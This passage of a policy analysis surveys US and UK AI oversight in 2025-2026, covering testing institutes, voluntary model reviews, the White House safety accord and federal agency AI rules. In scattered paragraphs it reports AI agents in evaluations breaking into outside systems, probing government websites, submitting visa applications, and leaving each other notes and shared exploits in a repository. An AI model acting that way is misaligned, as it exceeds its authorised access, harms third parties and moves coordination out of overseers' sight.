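Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own testing body. Its work afterward went beyond security. In March 2025, UK AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. In a later review of its year, it described a research partnership with Google DeepMind on topics including monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's effect on the economy.

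The UK institute is much larger than its American counterpart, with more than three times the staff. The Associated Press put the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six to one because it counts $15 million for the American center, including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

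OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the American tests, since CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies or the government chose not to publish. But it means the public has learned more about these American models' flaws from a British agency than from an American one.

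The UK institute has no power to block a release either, and it is close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Yet the institute publishes regularly, so closeness to political leaders does not by itself silence a testing body. Its publications let outsiders see at least some of what the testers tell ministers.

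However, the institute's access to American models depends on American goodwill. Sometime before October 2026, the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give the institute new models before release. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed this decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented. The request threatened the institute's ability to test new models before release, even though British policy had not changed. The reported reversal would not prevent the United States from making the same request again.

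### What a secret finding can achieve

Security is a sound reason to keep some test results secret. A detailed report might describe the instructions that defeat a model's safeguards, or the steps of a cyberattack that the model completed. Publishing those before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers. The case for secrecy is strongest when testers received a version of the model without safeguards, because outsiders have no other way to learn what that version can do.

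The case for withholding test results is weaker for a summary. A statement that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon warns the public without explaining how to get that help, although a malicious reader could learn from it which model to try. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of tests to show trends in what the most advanced systems can do. This protects sensitive details, but a hospital choosing between two products would need information about those particular products.

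The center's own record also complicates the argument. It published the weaknesses of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and no developer can recall, though secrecy might seem to matter more for such a model. The best reply is that attackers can run the same tests themselves, so they learned little from the report, while businesses deciding whether to use the model learned a lot. That reasoning would also support publishing tests of American models as the public can buy them, with their safeguards on. It cannot explain a pause on every report on an American model, if that is what the instruction amounts to. The pattern fits the center's task of comparing American and adversary systems at least as well as it fits a concern about attackers.

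Publication has risks for testing bodies as well. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. Reporting such failures invites criticism, but it also lets other testers avoid the same mistake and gives readers some reason to trust the agency when it reports that a test went well.

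A secret finding still has uses. The center can report a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model to its developer, which has good reasons to fix it, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the aims of the agreements. The center can also warn other agencies, which might strengthen their defenses or use their own legal powers, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos and Fable.

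If its findings stay secret, the center cannot put pressure on a developer that disagrees with them. Suppose it finds that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, and the company thinks the result is exaggerated and releases the model anyway. If the center can publish, the company has to defend its decision to customers, investors and legislators, and independent researchers can check whether the test was sound. Without publication, the company's decision stands unless a more powerful official intervenes. That official might have other reasons to favor or punish the company, and the public could not tell whether the test justified the official's decision.

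The Associated Press compared the center with the US agency for car safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The comparison overstates the center's power, because the center has no standards to enforce. A testing body without that power depends on publication more than a regulator does, since most of its leverage comes from informing the public.

### Proposals for a statute

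Several members of Congress want to write the center into law. In late June 2026, the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI's existing work a statutory basis and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more funding, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

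A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would license private organizations to audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft is unlikely to pass whole in this Congress because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats accept. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

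A statute would make the center much harder to abolish and would stop a president from rewriting its tasks through a secretary's press release. It would do less to protect the center's independence. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress cannot shield even the heads of independent commissions from dismissal, so a director inside the Commerce Department is unlikely to get better protection. Listing the center's present tasks in law would not end the dispute over publication either, because none of the six tasks requires it to publish a model evaluation. Congress would have to add that duty expressly, with an exception for details that would help attackers and a deadline for releasing the rest.

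## Replacing duties with voluntary review and company pledges

Substitution is a form of rollback in which a government replaces a legal duty with a voluntary commitment that no one can enforce. A company that once had to tell the government about a dangerous model may continue to do so, and may even share more than the law required, but it can stop at any time. In the United States, President Trump revoked the reporting duty for developers of the largest models in January 2025, but the voluntary review that partly replaces it dates only from June 2026.

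### Mythos and the abandoned draft

The US government's interest in reviewing models grew after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model can find highly complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of vulnerabilities.

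A government has reason to want such a model early, both to learn what an attacker could do with it and to let power companies, banks and hospitals use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Repairs take time, so defenders need access some weeks before everyone else.

Drafts of an executive order set the early-access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some officials had publicly compared the plan to government approval of new medicines, but the May 2026 draft was far less strict. It was voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

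Trump called off the signing on May 21 because he feared that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. The scheme was voluntary, so a developer that found the draft's 90 days for testing too long could have declined. Trump's worry makes more sense if he expected companies to find a White House request hard to refuse. Neither version gave the government any legal power, but the order he signed on June 2 cut the time requested for testing to up to 30 days.

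### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The two agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and two White House advisers, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

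Another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), notes the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The choice is technically defensible because the NSA knows far more than NIST about breaking into computers. But the NSA does most of its work in secret, and outsiders have few ways to question its judgments. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

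A participating developer asks the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service cites companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. Under the order, the access period ends when these partners get the model. That could be earlier than the public release, which news reports often gave as the end of the period.

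The order also says its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The clause applies only to that section, so agencies keep their powers under other laws. For example, the Commerce Department can still restrict exports of a model.

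The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new funding. The order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, but the department had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget. The Service also found it unclear what resources the classified test would need and which organizations would do the technical work.

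The voluntary review will also miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the government draws its criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. The same analysis also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would give attackers a new target. A mandatory review would create the same risk on a larger scale, since it would collect more information.

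### The unpublished framework

The administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4, 2026. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from the accounts of unnamed people, collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

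By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies review the models together. They want models as close to launch-ready as possible, and they keep them in high-security environments that log access in detail.

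Reviewing a model only when it is ready to launch saves effort, because early versions change, but it misses what happens during development. In May 2026, AI agents evaluating an unreleased model at OpenAI had trouble with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository and sharing partial exploits. The episode led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review in the last month before release comes too late for such an incident. Under Biden's reporting duty, officials would at least have known that such a model was being developed.

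The apparent exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Developers cannot recall an open model after release, so checking it beforehand matters more than it does for a closed one. Excluding Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba probably makes little difference, since they were unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA, but the exclusion also leaves out American developers of open models. Some companies that work with open weights feared that customers might prefer closed products that looked government-approved.

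Advocates of both stricter and lighter regulation criticized the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies it governs cannot protect the public. On September 9, ARI and others asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for lighter regulation of technology, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy, a "de facto licensing regime". A company that cannot read the criteria cannot plan for them or show that officials have treated it worse than a rival.

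### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September 2026 the debate widened from hacking to whether companies could control their own models. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed systems, including American and Australian government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. At the end of September, Trump signed a safety accord with the leading companies, though he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

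Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House lists under SpaceX, signed the accord on September 29. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the main drafter, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials.

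The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and that stop the models from accessing other people's systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

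This structure is sensible, and large banks organize their risk controls in much the same way. But bank supervisors can inspect those controls and penalize a bank that neglects them. The accord has no penalties, and it had no dates when it was signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord does state that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

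A company that broke a pledge might still face legal action for misleading customers or investors, but that would do little to stop it from releasing a dangerous model that it had described honestly.

The pledges were given deadlines on December 3, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

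The auditors are to be in place a month before the minimum standards, and each company writes its own standards. An auditor might therefore truthfully report that a company follows its own rules even when those rules are weak. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law determines who may do that work and what standards they apply. The accord, as reported, specifies neither for AI auditors. California began to fill part of this gap in early September, when its governor signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

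The task force has meanwhile started asking for the kind of information that the government gave up in 2025. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the warning as the task force's first "action". Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules when it adopted its charter on October 15, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The charter gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

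### The bill that failed on the same day

On the day Trump signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, requested the Senate's unanimous consent for an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single senator can block such a request. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, attributes this account to Warner's office. Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills this way in September, and Lau and colleagues describe both as attempts at binding safeguards.

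Because nobody voted, the objection to unanimous consent doesn't show that a majority opposed the bill. Senators often make such requests knowing that they will fail, to put the other side on record. The talks between the parties are better evidence of the mood in Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from two weeks earlier, in which Senate negotiators sought to make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a joint bill before the November elections. The House offered no alternative. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress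 continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

So the accord did not displace a law that was about to pass, but it may have made legislation less urgent, since legislators could point to commitments the companies had already made.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the same month Trump ruled out mandatory licensing under his order, the government required one company, Anthropic, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The Commerce Department did this by applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

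Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries, not to judge whether a product is safe to release at home. They give officials unusual freedom because the 2018 statute behind most of them exempts decisions from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public consultation and court review. An agency that uses this power therefore does not face the ordinary *State Farm* duty to justify its decisions.

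Whether this amounts to more oversight or less depends on which function of oversight is considered. As a power to act, it went further than anything in Biden's order. It was also fast, and a government may need to act on an ability that no rule foresaw before it can write one. But oversight also means setting conditions that others can know and meet. Anthropic had no published rule to show in advance how capable was too capable, and OpenAI and Google got no standard to apply to their own models. The public also could not judge whether the government would have treated another company the same way. That doubt is hard to dismiss because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and, as Transformer found, the testing center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

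The suspension also affects how voluntary the reviews are. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how measures of this kind affect companies' compliance. A developer that has watched the government block a competitor may submit its next model even if it would rather not, so more models would be reviewed. But it may also be less candid with reviewers, because what they learn could lead to another suspension.

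### Following one model through the arrangements

Suppose one of the accord's six signers finishes training a closed model in February 2027. The company never had to tell the government about the training run. In the first week of testing, its internal team discovers that the model can break into the software that controls an electricity grid.

Under the accord, this finding of a dangerous ability should go to the board's independent committee, and the outside auditor may see it while checking the company's controls. The accord's four layers report to the board, not to officials. The task force's reporting system might cover an actual break-in, but an ability that has so far appeared only in a test is not a breach, so the company could reasonably think it had nothing to report.

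The company now decides whether to ask for a review. If it does, officials examine the model for up to 30 days, and the NSA's director decides whether it is a covered frontier model. If it is, grid operators may get access as trusted partners and start repairing their systems, which could be the most useful result of the review. The public hears nothing official, because the test is classified and the government's testing center has been told to pause its public reports.

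Officials may urge the company to wait longer, but the order gives them no power to require it. Apart from the company, only an agency with some other legal power could stop the release, most likely the Commerce Department through export controls. If the company never asks for a review, the government may still find out through the testing center's agreements, which are also voluntary, or from an employee or a journalist. If the company plans to publish the weights, the review appears not to apply.

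Under the reporting duty Biden imposed, officials could have had months of warning and later seen the test result, though they could not have stopped the release either.

| | Reporting duty of 2023 | Review and accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once Commerce required a report | None |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a public compute threshold | Developers that submit closed models, and six signers |
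| When officials learn of a model | From the planning of the training run | Shortly before release, if the developer asks for a review |
| What they receive | Written reports, including red-team results | Access to the model |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-copying | Mainly cyber abilities in the review; also biological and chemical threats and unintended behavior in the accord |
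| Outside audit | Not required | Promised, with no date for completion |
| Information for the public | None required | None required |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, though Commerce has used export controls |

Compared with January 2025, the new order and the accord gave officials a closer view of fewer models. Experts who can use a model will often learn more than they would from the developer's own description, and Biden's order did not require an outside auditor or a board committee. But the newer arrangements have less legal force and give less warning. They still added oversight compared with May 2026.

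### The case for voluntary arrangements

Voluntary pledges predate the accord. In 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented this as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and binding duties for the largest models followed three months later. Defenders of the accord can fairly argue that it might lead to law in the same way, and Zuckerberg described it as something for the industry to build on. But the 2026 pledges came after the government had removed a duty, and Congress had no agreed bill.

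Speed is a weak argument for voluntary pledges over duties, because a president can arrange either faster than Congress can legislate. Companies agreed to the accord within about a week of the state dinner at which Zuckerberg and Johnson discussed the idea, while the Senate could not agree on a text. But Commerce sent out its mandatory survey 88 days after Biden signed his order, while the accord gives companies 93 days from signing just to hire an auditor.

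Voluntary arrangements are also supposed to be more flexible than mandatory rules, but the government can update both. It can revise its classified test as models improve, and when the compute threshold in Biden's order went out of date, Commerce could have replaced it.

A stronger argument for voluntary review is that it encourages companies to cooperate with testers. Testers learn most when a company gives them a model without its safeguards and explains how the model works, but a company that expects punishment may share only what it must. A duty to report test results can also discourage companies from testing. Some companies have also limited development or release without a legal order. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

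The following day, however, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule. Lau and colleagues cover both events, which together suggest that the company restrained itself only after its models had broken into other people's systems. Critics of self-policing want someone outside the company to be able to require restraint sooner. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, argues that this oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

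Voluntary restraint can also expose companies to antitrust suits. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of that case, companies mostly avoid this risk when they hold back a product because a law requires it, rather than because they agreed to do so with competitors.

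## Loosening the rules on governments' own use of AI

Governments also write rules for the AI systems they use themselves. A person who distrusts a bank's software can change banks, but a veteran, an asylum seeker or a taxpayer can't switch to another government. Agencies already use AI extensively in such services. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 52% of the AI uses that the US Social Security Administration reported for 2025 supported service delivery and benefits processing. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, 45% supported health care, and at the Justice Department, 54% supported law enforcement.

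The main rules for civilian agencies' use of AI are memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Biden's budget director issued the first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, in March 2024. Trump's Executive Order 14179 required a rewrite, and OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

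Both memos are only guidance, and M-24-10 expressly created no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's AI could not sue to enforce that memo.

### The two memos on use

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, a single category |
| Exempting a use on the sensitive list | The agency's chief AI officer decides after a written risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days | Another official may decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing; OMB sees the decision on request |
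| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and data quality | Similar subjects, plus costs and a signature from the person accepting the risk |
| Testing | Before use and at least once a year | Before use, then periodically "where feasible" |
| Discrimination | Measure gaps in performance between demographic groups, and reduce them or stop | Plan for and monitor possible violations of civil rights law |
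| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable | Not required |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, for a specific use | The same |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |
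| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Publication | Yearly inventory, with summaries of exemptions and waivers | The same |

Much of the old guidance survived. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, and they must assess and test sensitive tools, train the people who operate them, and stop using any tool that does not comply. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described the new guidance as similar to the old. The signature requirement is arguably an improvement, because it records who decided to accept a risk.

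The most serious loss is probably M-24-10's requirement that agencies tell people when the use of AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. M-25-21 keeps the appeal but drops this notice, and people who do not know that software contributed to a decision are unlikely to challenge it.

The new memo also no longer requires agencies to compare a tool's performance across demographic groups. A tool can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes about one group, even if nobody intended it. Without that comparison, monitoring for violations of civil rights law may not reveal the problem.

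OMB also delayed the safeguards. The deadline for agencies to adopt those in M-24-10 had passed four months before OMB rescinded them, and OMB then gave agencies another year to put similar ones in place. Some agencies needed time to adapt their procedures, but OMB could have kept the old safeguards in force in the meantime.

### The two memos on purchasing

The federal government bought more than $100 billion of information technology in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). These purchases give it considerable influence over what vendors offer. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-24-18 Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* summarizes the three aims of Biden's purchasing memo, M-24-18, as cooperation between officials, management of risk and performance, and a competitive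 market.

OMB replaced M-24-18, its 2024 memo on buying AI, with M-25-22 on the same day that it issued M-25-21. The new memo still addresses dependence on a single vendor and still limits vendors' use of government data to train their commercial products. It adds a strong preference for American AI, which the National Law Review identifies as one of the main differences in the 2025 memos.

The memos on use also contained purchasing advice, which OMB cut more heavily. M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of safety tests. It also encouraged agencies to check whether the data behind a face recognition system was lawful and accurate, and to consider how much energy a large model consumed. M-25-21 omits all of this, though it still encourages agencies to document a product's limitations and test it in real conditions. The omitted items were only recommendations,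 so removing them has little legal effect.

### What counts as high-impact

Almost every safeguard in M-25-21 depends on whether an agency classifies a tool as high-impact. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called this definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

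However, M-24-10 used the same phrase in its own test. The bigger change was to the list of sensitive purposes for which OMB presumes the safeguards apply. Under Biden, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome on the list, as Brookings notes. Now it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision, so a tool that influences an official's decision without being a principal basis for it can fall outside the presumption.

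Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it could require a full impact assessment for a tool that only searches case files. The Biden presumption was a reasonable compromise.

An August 2026 memo from OPM, the government's personnel office, shows how much the phrase can exclude. The memo, covered in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result supplies a separate justification for the decision. Yet M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as a sensitive purpose, and a tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees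 it.

OPM's distinction holds if the official examines the evidence afresh. But that takes time, and agencies have fewer people to do it. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to check the AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency in that position could not honestly rely on OPM's reasoning.

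### A tool that flags benefit claims for fraud

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It buys a tool that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The tool flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the claims it flags are honest.

If the agency suspends payment as soon as the tool flags a claim, both memos apply, because the tool's output is the basis for the suspension and the new memo lists detecting benefit fraud as a sensitive purpose (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). Under either memo, the agency has to test the tool first and write an impact assessment, which should reveal the 4,950 false alarms. It also has to offer a human review where that is appropriate or practicable.

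Under M-24-10, the agency would also have had to check whether false alarms fell more heavily on groups such as older or disabled claimants, and to tell people that AI had contributed to the decision against them. M-24-10 made sensible allowances for fraud work. The agency could delay notice during an active investigation, and it did not have to consult the people it was investigating or let claimants opt out of a tool used only against fraud. Under M-25-21, a claimant can still appeal, and other laws may require notice that payments have stopped, but the memo does not require the agency to tell claimants that it used AI.

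Suppose the tool only ranks claims for an investigator to open, and the investigator decides whether to stop payment. Under M-24-10, the safeguards would probably still have applied, since the ranking significantly influences who comes under investigation. To exempt the tool, the chief AI officer would have needed a written risk assessment. Under M-25-21, an official can conclude that the investigator's review, rather than the ranking, is the principal basis for the decision. The agency then has to publish a summary of that conclusion, but it does not have to test the tool or assess its impact. An investigator with a heavy caseload might still approve most of the tool's suggestions, and honest claimants would then wait longer for their money.

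### What agencies reported

A statute requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, so OMB could not abolish the inventories by memo. The 2025 inventories have nearly 70% more entries than the 2024 ones. They list 445 high-impact uses (12.3% of the total), compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses (16.5%) in 2024.

The lower share is weak evidence that agencies were avoiding the safeguards. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is now high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that had needed safeguards in 2024, 175 kept them and 32 lost them, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying the AI was not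 the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained safeguards.

Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for AI that is presumed high-impact but that the agency has "determined" is not. Some of those decisions are surely right, but the category is a quarter the size of the high-impact category.

Even where the safeguards applied, Brookings found that the records for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information about them. A blank field prevents outsiders from checking whether a safeguard is in place, though it does not prove that the safeguard is missing.

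The April 2026 deadline improved compliance unevenly. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of operation. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Energy Department reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

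FedScoop found one waiver in use, for an Energy Department document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Most inventories do not mention waivers, so there may be others. M-25-21 does not provide for extensions. Agencies that were not ready were supposed to switch off the noncompliant AI, but the memo leaves it to each agency to do so.

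Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses. It had also retired "Hurricane Score", which immigration officers had used since 2019 to predict whether people would abscond. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveler identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguard details it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although the tool had been in use since September 2025. The inventory also shows that ICE had used an AI translation tool for a year before listing it as deployed.

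Auditors have found similar problems elsewhere:

- **Internal Revenue Service (IRS).** The agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and 65 of them were exempt from public reporting or too sensitive for it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. The same report found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. In September 2026 a Treasury inspector general examined five uses and found no testing documents for four of them (FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026)). Staff said they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The IRS promised to finish its overdue impact assessments by November, seven months after the deadline.
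- **Small Business Administration.** The agency had identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general told it to improve how it classifies them and to set up an AI governance board, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports.

Agencies kept poor records before the Trump administration issued M-25-21, and auditors had criticized their inventories for years. But the administration's looser test for high-impact uses gives agencies an easy way to avoid the problem.

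### Military and intelligence uses

Neither use memo covers AI in national security systems. Biden set the rules for those systems in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, and an accompanying framework that prohibited certain uses. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies could not remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained people oversaw it.

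The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because the framework was the main guidance issued under NSM-25.

The rescission took effect immediately, but officials had 90 days, until September 3, to write a new policy governing AI in national security systems. The new policy should follow M-25-21 where appropriate, but M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. NSPM-11 forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. These limits overlap with parts of the old list, though the ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The clearest losses are the specific prohibitions that went beyond existing law, such as the one on final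 immigration decisions.

The White House argued that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*). Neither complaint explains why the government needed to drop the rule on nuclear weapons or the testing condition for casualty estimates. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights in practice (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*).

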